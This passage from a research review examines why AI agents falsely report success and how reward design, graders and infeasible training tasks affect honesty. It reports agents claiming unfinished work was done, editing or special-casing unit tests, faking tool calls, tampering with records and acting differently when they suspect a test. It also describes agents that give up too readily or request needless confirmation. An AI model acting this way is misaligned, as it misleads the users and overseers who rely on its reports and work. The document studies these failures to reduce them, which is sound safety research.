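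Højmark and colleagues tested the same thing with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, at four points in training and on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training against all three. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents, because that should have produced larger effects in every pairing. The increase was uneven across tasks. It was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but smaller or uncertain on two of the other sets they examined closely.

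The link to rewards is more direct in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The safety group Redwood Research trained a copy of it on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted, and the copy learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues tested both the original and the copy under opposite beliefs about which of two ways of building a list in Python the grader prefers. Swapping the beliefs shifted the original model's choices towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the copy's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training increased the shift from 2 points to 15.

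None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general than one trick. But the result concerns the style of its code, and nobody measured whether the trained copy also made more false claims about its work.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but a model trained to please users often appeared to favour the grader. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the tasks were short. Still, it is the best evidence so far from a commercial training run that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on the grader. Work at Anthropic also supports this. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its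 training reward fell.

### Greenblatt's hypothesis

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt proposed an explanation for a wider set of behaviours. He suggests that training has given models a fairly general tendency to make their work look successful, which he calls *apparent-success-seeking*, and that the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He expects this tendency to be a jumble of habits that happened to score well, helped along by something like motivated reasoning, rather than a single goal that models deliberately pursue.

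His evidence comes mostly from months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked to reproduce a research paper and extend it, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. When asked to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, it wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines, saw errors showing it had failed, and reported the task was done.

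Two patterns in these accounts are relevant to the role of rewards. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the harder parts of a task, particularly where nobody would notice right away. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. He also required the agent to state that it had thoroughly completed the task before it could stop, and it sometimes did so when this plainly wasn't true.

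He acknowledges that he often gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them to run unsupervised, which probably makes the problem more common. He can't always tell whether an agent is misaligned or just not capable enough, and he describes many of his explanations as guesses. He also isn't sure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers fixed the incentives in their existing training tasks. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work of comparable difficulty. OverclaimBench appeared five months later, and the newer Claude models in it still oversold incomplete reviews, though on quite different tasks.

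One person's experience with two models is weak evidence for a general cause, but the details are more useful because some of them fit other explanations poorly.

### Rival explanations

Agents might make false claims for reasons that have little to do with graders rewarding those claims. The explanations overlap, and several may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
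|---|---|
| Training rewarded the appearance of success | False claims are most common where graders couldn't check the work, and they change with the model's beliefs about the grader |
| The agent can't tell that it failed | It gives the same wrong answer when someone asks directly whether it finished |
| The agent imitates human reports | It makes false claims about as often before reinforcement learning as after it |
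| The agent runs out of context | False claims become rare when it has plenty of room |
| In training, "done" was always true | False claims appear on harder tasks even though no grader ever rewarded one |

**Inability to notice failure.** Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof containing an error and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference. It had recognised a familiar argument rather than checked the one it was given. But its reports also stated that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none.

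This explanation fits the rest of the evidence less well. Greenblatt's agents could say what they had left out as soon as he asked. In the delegation experiment, more capable models in the same family were no less likely to mislead about an incomplete review, although they should be better at noticing that a review is incomplete. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra compares a report with the records behind it. It scored 93% on a measure that balances false alarms and misses, so the records usually contain enough information to show that a claim is false.

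Questioning an agent afterwards is an imperfect test of what it knew when it claimed success. The question may prompt the agent to check something for the first time, or suggest to it that something is wrong. Greenblatt found that asking an agent to look for issues sometimes led it to assume that there must be one. Researchers could control for this by asking the same question after runs that were complete. If agents also confess to omissions that never happened, their confessions are weak evidence of what they knew.

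A model might write "all tests pass" after a failed run because it imitates human reports. People write up finished work more often than abandoned work, and they sometimes exaggerate. None of these studies tests this explanation directly by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning on the same failed runs. The early o3 checkpoint often broke its promise, which suggests that some of the dishonesty was there early on, but that checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning.

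Imitation of human writing doesn't easily explain other details. Hardly any human writing describes someone using a web browser to do a sum and then pretending to have searched, so a model is unlikely to have learned calculator hacking from it. Human colleagues also sometimes admit doubt, but Greenblatt virtually never saw an agent write that it might have got something wrong, and he would consider a colleague who reported like this pathologically dishonest. Nor does imitation explain why o3 became more responsive to beliefs about its grader as training went on.

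**Context limits.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that is running out of room has a reason to stop. Greenblatt saw signs of this in Opus 4.5, which often declared a task finished just before it reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Opus 4.6, which has a limit of a million tokens, tended to stop later, at around 500,000 to 700,000. He suspects that training penalised long runs or cut them off.

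OverclaimBench was designed to rule out a simple shortage of context space. The smallest context window among the eight proprietary models holds 500,000 tokens. Four of the five collections would fill at most 27% of it, and the smallest would fill 3.5%. The proof review would fill 76%, which leaves much less room for the agent's own work, and Smyth and colleagues don't rule out context limits for the open-weight models. Using subagents, which each start with an empty context, raised the share of files that agents touched, but the reviews that remained incomplete were no more honest. A lack of room can explain why an agent stops early, but not why it then claims to have read everything, since admitting the gap takes no more space.

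Smyth and colleagues offer two readings of their results. One is that graders reward convincing reports, and the other is that the agent carried over a habit from easier tasks. If the agent could finish every training task, then doing the work and saying it was done would always have earned the same reward, and training could have taught either. The difference would appear only on a task so long that finishing it took far more effort than saying "done". Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It can happen even if the grader makes no mistakes, so a developer could check every reward and find nothing wrong.

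This seems unlikely in its pure form, because agents fail many of their training tasks, as the groups with no successful attempt show. A weaker version is quite plausible, because even under an exact check, an agent can learn to say "done" in successful runs and carry that habit into failed ones.

Both readings predict more false claims on harder tasks, but they differ on whether an agent's beliefs about the grader should matter. The late o3 checkpoint became more honest on learning that graders reward honesty, which a model that says "done" out of habit would have no reason to do. Habit also wouldn't lead an agent to choose which parts of a task to skip according to how visible the gap would be. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents' attempts to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. The agents' behaviour went well beyond a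 habit of announcing success. Those that expected the scorer to read their records tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because OpenAI can inspect its own graders and training runs, but it applies to only one model, from 2025.

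Smyth and colleagues did not test what causes overclaiming, and their results fit either explanation. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, including some that the model can't yet do. A lenient judge would grade one copy, and an exact check of the end state would grade the other. Both copies, and a third that had received no reinforcement learning, would then review a large collection of files. If only the copy with the lenient judge made more false claims than the third copy, the lenient judge would be the cause. If both trained copies did, the habit would be enough to cause false claims without a lenient judge. Bottman and Oblomkov's payoff experiments come close to this design, but they used small models that gave short answers and had no tools.

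## Training on tasks that cannot be done

Much of the difficulty in grading an agent's report is finding out what the agent did. A developer can avoid this by setting a task that can't be done. For example, if the shop switches off its payment service before the agent starts, no refund can go through. The grader can then, without checking the orders database, mark any message announcing a refund as false.

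For a task that cannot be done, the chance that the work is right, q in the payoff rule, is zero. The grader can automatically reject every claim of success, so its false-positive rate, f, is also zero. A claim of success then earns nothing, or loses c points if there is a penalty, so any positive reward for admitting failure makes admission the better choice.

The training update also reverses direction. Suppose five of the eight attempts in a group claim success and three admit failure. If each admission earns 1 and each claim earns 0, the average reward is 0.375, so the admissions get an advantage of +0.625 and the claims get −0.375. With the lenient judge in the earlier example, the same mix produced an update toward claiming success. As before, training can reinforce admissions only if the agent admits failure in at least one attempt.

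The grader does have to decide whether the message claims success, but that is far easier than checking the work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives some idea of how hard checking can be. Its coding tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass, so every passing run must have cheated. Language models that read the runs to look for cheating caught 86–89% of it on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects.

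### Removing a tool

Taking away a tool doesn't always make a task infeasible, since an agent may complete it another way. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, therefore look for tools that the agent can't replace. Their program, FeasiGen, has GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task and keeps the tasks that all three complete. It then removes the tools that appear in every successful run. From 2,327 tasks in four benchmarks, including τ-bench, it produced 1,036 infeasible ones.

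Three successful runs can't rule out another way to complete a task, so two people checked 283 of the tasks to see whether any remaining tool could do the job. They confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. If the rest of the set is similar, an agent could still complete about 55 of the 1,036 tasks. Training on those 55 would reward the agent for wrongly reporting that they were impossible.

In the tests, each model had to judge whether a task was feasible before starting and send a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks on average. Qwen3.5-9B carried on with 73.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 106 of the 107 tasks from τ-bench. These rates are high given that the models were told to check. However, an agent that carries on may still admit failure at the end, so the rates don't measure false success.

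Some models produced an answer anyway. In 91 of the 100 such cases that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model had called none of the required tools. They suspect that it had memorised answers from these public benchmarks. It is unclear how many of the answers were right, because the paper gives identical counts for infeasible tasks "correctly completed" and for runs in which the model didn't stop. A memorised answer could be right even though the agent didn't do the task, so a developer who builds infeasible tasks from public benchmarks can't assume that every answer is wrong.

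Planning first made agents much less likely to continue with infeasible tasks. When Qwen3.5-122B planned the task and a different model carried it out, the pair continued with 2.6–4.1% of infeasible tasks, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required abilities before the first tool call reveals which ones are missing. The lower rate is an improvement only if the planner doesn't also reject feasible tasks.

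### Planting a wrong answer in a test

Zhong and colleagues change the tests rather than the tools. In one version they alter a single expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. In the other they keep the original test and add one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to prioritize the written task description over the tests, and to stop and explain if the two conflict.

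Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the software projects, the researchers then ran the reference solution and an empty submission, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8% of the single-value changes and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because one or both passed. The short programming problems had no reference solutions, so the researchers didn't check them this way.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the software project tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input, redefined what "equal" means, or counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return two different results for the same input.

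These figures measure cheating, which only partly overlaps with false reporting. An agent that writes special code for the faulty test and says so has cheated but reported it honestly, while one that leaves the test failing and announces a complete fix has made a false claim without cheating. After a successful cheat, "all tests pass" is literally true, so a grader would have to look for what the message leaves out.

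Some agents cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The models were not retrained, so some of what looks like a dishonest disposition may come from being repeatedly prompted to try again.

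Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used similar faulty tests with newer models. GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. When its instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but those agents worked in teams. This fits the earlier evidence that an agent's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards.

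Recognising a faulty test doesn't always stop an agent from cheating on it. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered GPT-5.6-luna's cheating rate only from 95% to 81%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Withholding an input

Tasks that depend on a missing file or image need the least checking to confirm that they can't be done. If a user asks about a chart that isn't there, the model can't work out the answer, although it may guess correctly. The same goes for an agent asked to summarise a contract it can't open.

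Some benchmarks already contain requests that a written rule forbids, such as the ticket changes in τ-bench's airline tasks. The benchmark's designers wrote the rule, so they know the ticket should stay unchanged. To train honest reporting on such tasks, a developer would have to grade the agent's message as well as the database.

### OpenAI's training of GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the use of infeasible tasks in training a commercial model. Its predecessor, o3, sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken, said that it had finished tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came from settings in which earlier models had been especially deceptive:

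- Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access, missing hardware, or far too much work.
- Questions that required a tool such as a web browser, which OpenAI had switched off or set to return errors.
- Requests with something important missing, such as a question about an absent image.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5 and o3 on similar tasks. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives results for the next two models. The table shows the share of responses counted as deceptive for these four reasoning models.

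| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Sample of real traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The tests may have changed between the two cards, so comparing models within each pair is safer than comparing all four. The missing-image figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from prompts that didn't require a strict answer format.

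GPT-5 was dishonest 90% less often than o3 when images were missing, 82% less often when tools were broken and 64% less often on coding tasks, but only 56% less often in real traffic. We would expect this gap if the training worked best on tasks similar to those it used. GPT-5 also improved only modestly on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that a model should decline because they lack information or have no answer. It correctly declined 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3.

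These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the infeasible tasks, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The traffic figures also depend on a monitor that reads the model's private reasoning. When OpenAI tested the monitor on labelled conversations, about 81% of its flags were correct and it caught about 84% of the deceptive cases.

### Uneven progress in later models

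GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on missing images and impossible coding tasks, yet it was less deceptive in real traffic. OpenAI traced part of the problem with images to prompts that required a strict format, such as a single integer. A model can't follow such a format and also say that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 answered these prompts as if the image were there 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. But it also did worse with looser formats, so the strict format can't be the whole explanation.

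Some of the coding failures are debatable. In one group of tasks, the request didn't match the codebase the agent had to work on, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model was making a real attempt rather than claiming success without trying. That seems fair, provided the agent tells the user what it has done. A developer therefore has to decide which substitutes the user would accept before calling a task infeasible.

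OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much larger gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

The improvement on ordinary work was smaller. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to agents, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 19.46% of Sol's runs and 13.62% of Astra's, a 30% drop, for milder kinds of misbehaviour, which include overclaiming success and many other faults. OpenAI changed Astra's training at several stages, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so we can't isolate the effect of infeasible tasks from these results either.

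### Learning to spot the obstacle

An agent can earn every reward for admitting failure without learning to assess its own work. Suppose every infeasible training task has either a missing file or a tool that always returns an error. An agent that admits failure only when it meets an obvious obstacle then earns as much reward as one that admits failure whenever its work has failed. Their reports differ only when the work fails without an obvious obstacle, such as when an agent reads nine of twelve contracts and stops.

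OverclaimBench tests that situation, and the GPT-5.6 models' reports on it were mostly misleading, which is what the narrower rule would produce. This isn't proof, because other parts of GPT-5.6's training may have encouraged false claims, and its reports might have been worse without training on the infeasible tasks.

A capable model may also recognise that a task is intentionally impossible. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and added a forbidden shortcut to the surrounding systems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately, so they were nearly infeasible in practice. But Astra often reasoned about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it, and OpenAI found that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible. If a model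 behaves well because it suspects a test, it may not behave as well on a real task, such as handling a customer's refund.

Stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain why Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in the simulated coding work. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still received 57% fewer flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. However, a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

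Developers can make the narrow rule earn less reward by pairing each infeasible task with a nearly identical feasible one. FeasiGen and ImpossibleBench both start from feasible tasks, so the pairs already exist. Including errors that disappear on a retry would stop the agent from treating every error as a reason to quit. It would also help to include obstacles that appear only after some work, such as a payment service that handles two refunds and rejects the third.

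To find out whether honesty about infeasible tasks transfers to other failures, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes infeasible tasks. The developer could then compare what the copies report on feasible tasks that both fail, where the agent has to detect its own mistake. Testing them on missing images wouldn't show whether honesty transfers, because the copy trained on missing images would already have been trained to recognize them.

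### Giving up on work it could do

An agent could also learn to give up too easily. Suppose a developer mixes 80 feasible tasks with 20 infeasible ones. The agent earns 1 point for completing a feasible task or for admitting that an infeasible one can't be done, and nothing otherwise. If it tries every feasible task, it completes 36 of the 40 easier ones and 12 of the 40 harder ones.

| Agent's policy | Feasible tasks completed | Infeasible tasks admitted | Total score |
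|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives up | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Never admits failure | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Gives up on anything that looks hard | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Tries everything, then admits its failures | 48 | 20 | 68 |

The agent that always gives up and the best agent in the table both get full marks on the infeasible tasks, so a developer who tested only on those tasks couldn't tell them apart. Scores also depend on the mix of tasks. If 60 of the 100 tasks were infeasible and half of the remaining 40 were easy, an agent that always gives up would earn 60 points, while one that never admits failure would earn 24.

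Trying every task scores highest here because effort isn't penalized. Suppose the agent can't tell the 40 harder tasks from the 20 infeasible ones until it has done a good deal of work. Trying all 60 earns 12 more points than giving up on them immediately, or 0.2 points per task. If each attempt loses the agent more than 0.2 points, perhaps through a penalty for long runs, it scores higher by giving up on all 60. Adding infeasible tasks lowers this threshold. With 80 of them, the extra 12 points are spread over 120 tasks, so giving up scores higher once the deduction exceeds 0.1 points per attempt.

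Stopping early on infeasible tasks saves a lot of computation. In the FeasiGen tests, models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they carried on until they failed as when they stopped. The size of the reward for admission also matters, because models can learn to admit defeat too often. Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics models ended up saying "I don't know" to nearly everything.

An agent can leave work undone without admitting failure, for example by asking "Shall I go ahead?" after the customer has already agreed. In its checks on GPT-5.4, OpenAI counted unnecessary requests for confirmation as a deceptive behaviour that it had already found in GPT-5.1. A grader that accepts any sign of hesitation as honesty could encourage such requests.

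### Blocked tasks without a reward for stopping

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included infeasible tasks in training but gave no reward for recognising them, because such a reward could encourage the agent to stop too soon. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on customer-service tasks at an online shop and made its tools fail in controlled ways. For some failures, retrying could work, while others required the agent to switch to another tool. In the infeasible runs, every route stayed blocked until the end, so the agent was supposed to pass the customer to a human. The researchers began training without infeasible runs, then raised their share to 10% and finally to 25%.

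A completed task earned up to 1 point, with a deduction for long runs. An unfinished one earned

reward = 0.3 × (required actions taken / all required actions) × repetition factor.

The repetition factor is normally 1. It falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes it four times.

Suppose a blocked refund requires four actions and the agent gets credit for two before it stops. It earns 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15. If it keeps calling the blocked payment tool, it earns nothing. The reward discourages pointless repetition, but the agent earns the same 0.15 whether it admits the problem or tells the customer the money is on its way. The encouragement to hand over to a human came from the agent's prompt during training, which included instructions to retry, then try alternatives, and transfer the customer only after exhausting those options.

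The agent passed customers to a human in 23.7% of runs before the blocked tasks appeared and in 33.3% later. If both figures cover all runs and the rate on feasible tasks didn't change, the final mix of tasks implies that the agent handed over about 62% of the blocked ones. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues treat the rise only as a sign of how training was going, since it doesn't show whether the agent stopped at the right times. They also say their results don't establish that the reward taught the agent to abstain.

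Training on the blocked tasks did not visibly harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks. On 402 new tasks with working tools, the trained model completed 64.5% without the extra guidance in its prompt, compared with 64.3% before training. When tools failed at random, it completed 26.4%, up from 20.1%. An agent that had learned to give up would have done worse on both. But these results come from one training run of this model, and they measure whether it completed tasks, not whether its messages were honest.

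### Tasks that are only partly infeasible

Many real tasks can be done only in part. Suppose an agent is asked to review twelve supplier contracts, but three are missing from the folder. The agent should report that it reviewed nine and couldn't find the other three. The developer knows in advance that "I reviewed all twelve" is false, but doesn't know whether the agent read the nine that were there.

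If a grader gives full reward for any admission of failure, an agent that writes "I couldn't finish because three contracts are missing" gets the same reward whether it carefully reviewed the other nine or read none of them. It could even add the false claim that it had checked those nine thoroughly and still get full reward. The agent might also fail to mention the work it did finish, and a user who reads only that the review failed may start over, even though nine rows of the spreadsheet are finished and correct.

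Existing methods handle partly infeasible tasks poorly. FeasiGen has the model decide whether it can do a task before it starts, so there is no partial work to describe. *BENCH2ROBUST* gives some credit for partial work but none for describing it accurately. OpenAI's training included partly infeasible tasks, but rewarding the model for admitting failure on them would also require checking the rest of its report.

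For the contracts, a grader would have to confirm that the message names the three missing files, that the agent opened the other nine, and that their rows in the spreadsheet are right. Only the first check can rely on what the developer knew in advance. For the other two, the grader has to inspect the trajectory and the end state, just as it would on an ordinary task.

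## Changing what success, failure and false claims earn

On ordinary tasks a developer doesn't know in advance which claims are false, so the reward has to favour accurate reports without relying on that knowledge. The simplest designs keep one score for the whole run and change how many points each result earns. Under the payoff rule, an accepted claim of success earns 1 point, a rejected one loses c points, and an admission of failure earns h points.

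### Confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse the same choice in question answering, where all-or-nothing grading favours guessing over "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, T, in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds T, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses T/(1 − T) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Some national exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

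This is the payoff rule with h set to zero. A claim then pays when A, its chance of acceptance, is above c/(1 + c), and setting c to T/(1 − T) makes that threshold equal to T. A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a target of 75% needs 3, and a target of 90% needs 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Developers could likewise instruct an agent to report a task as done only if it is more than 75% sure. Grading errors would shift the actual threshold, the chance of success above which claiming success earns more reward on average than not claiming it. With a grader that passes 95% of successful work and 20% of failed work, a target of 75% produces a threshold of 73%, close to the intended one. If the grader passed 60% of failed work, the threshold would fall to 43%. A target of 50% would then have no effect, because even work that had certainly failed would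 pass more than half the time.

Kalai and colleagues want the target stated because no single behaviour is right for every penalty. A model that reads the target can adjust accordingly.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This amounts to a fixed confidence target of 50%, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

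The difference matters most on questions the model can't answer. The two-valued reward gives wrong answers and "I don't know" the same score on these questions, while the three-valued reward scores "I don't know" above the group's average.

The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Almost all the remaining responses were "I don't know".

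| Model | Right, two values | Right, three values | Wrong, two values | Wrong, three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, without | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% |

In the first row, the three-valued reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. So roughly one in five of the answers replaced by "I don't know" would have been right, well below the 50% at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward.

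Wei and colleagues also varied h, the reward for "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering and saying "I don't know" earn the same on average when the chance of being right is (h + 1)/2. These are the results for the Llama model with documents on one of the four sets.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
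| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behavior changed in the predicted direction each time. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

### How much an admission should earn

An agent can spend a long time on a task before it knows whether it has succeeded, which puts two limits on h, the reward for admitting failure. The lower limit applies once the agent has failed. A false claim of success then earns f(1 + c) − c on average, where f is the grader's false-positive rate, so h must be higher than that.

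The upper limit comes from the agent that hasn't started. It can admit defeat immediately and collect h. Alternatively, it can do the work, which takes k points off its reward and succeeds with probability w, and then report honestly. If the grader passes a share t of successful work, that earns

w(t(1 + c) − c) + (1 − w)h − k.

This is more than h only when h is below t(1 + c) − c − k/w. Putting the limits together gives

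f(1 + c) − c < h < t(1 + c) − c − k/w.

Suppose that t is 0.95, the work costs 0.1 points and there is no penalty. These values of h satisfy both limits:

| Share of failed work the grader passes | Agent succeeds half the time | Agent succeeds one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.20 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 to 0.75 | None |
| 80% | None | None |

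If a developer uses the same h for every task, it must be below the upper limit for the hardest task worth attempting. With the 50% grader, any h high enough to make failed agents admit failure also makes agents give up on the harder task before they start.

A penalty widens the range of allowed values for h. With the easier task and the grader that passes 80% of failed work, a penalty of 1 allows values between 0.6 and 0.7. But the range closes again if the grader really passes 85%, and an error of that size is easy to make because false-positive rates can rise by far more than 5 points when runs get longer. Lowering the false-positive rate to 20% would leave a range from 0.20 to 0.75 without any penalty, so the developer should improve the grader first.

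The range is empty exactly when w(t − f)(1 + c) is no more than k, which is also the condition under which a dishonest agent gains nothing by doing the work. If the grader is lenient enough for this to hold, no reward for admitting failure can make the work worthwhile.

### Search agents that refuse

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested rewards for abstaining on agents that search Wikipedia over several steps, then either answer or abstain by saying that they lack enough information. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. A reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch abstain on 99.9% of questions. Without that reward, the model answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

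A competent agent would earn less by refusing for 0.05 points than by answering, so the long-run payoffs don't explain this collapse. But an untrained agent fails much more often, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation may have made the collapse worse. In a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.05 points or a full point.

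The model did much better when it first learned from 5,000 searches by a stronger model. This fits the schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov tried on logic puzzles, which starts out generous and then cuts back.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Adapted to each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

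For the last row, Zhang and colleagues estimated the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly and set the reward for refusing at 1 − p^0.2. Refusing earned 0.13 points on a question the model answered correctly half the time, and 0.45 on one it answered correctly one time in twenty. They also lowered the reward whenever the agent refused more often than expected. The adapted reward avoided about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2 and kept four more right answers per 100 questions. It also prevented the collapse in training from scratch, and the agent trained that way answered 45.9% of questions correctly and refused 24.6%.

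The small exponent matters because with an exponent of 1, refusing the hardest questions would earn 0.95 points, and the share of right answers fell to 45.8%. *TIAR* (2026) goes further and gives "I don't know" a full point when all the model's attempts at a question fail, zero when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed. If this were applied to long tasks, an agent could earn the full reward without attempting the ones it has yet to learn.

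A developer could instead make the reward for admitting failure depend on how much work the agent did first. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues took a step in this direction by giving partial credit for unfinished customer-service tasks. Without it, all attempts at a task would have earned the same reward on 38% of their training tasks. If partial credit also required an accurate report, an agent that quit at once would earn nothing, but an agent could still earn some credit by doing the easy steps and stopping.

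### Penalties that lose their size

GRPO can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight attempts admit failure and one claims success. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the claim gets an advantage of +2.65 if the grader accepts it and −2.65 if the grader rejects it, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that once claims are rare, training acts as though every penalty were 1. A penalty of 4.5 should discourage claims with less than an 82% chance of acceptance, but in that case GRPO would encourage any claim with more than a 50% chance.

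The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards, as He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Groups in their training runs rarely contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. They think this explains why an earlier attempt to train one model on many confidence targets produced nearly the same behaviour at every target.

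They dropped the division, but then the largest penalties dominated training. So they multiplied all the rewards for a given target by (1 − T)^b, which shrinks them most at high targets, and raised b from 0 to 1 as training went on. The break-even point stays at T because the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are all multiplied by the same positive number.

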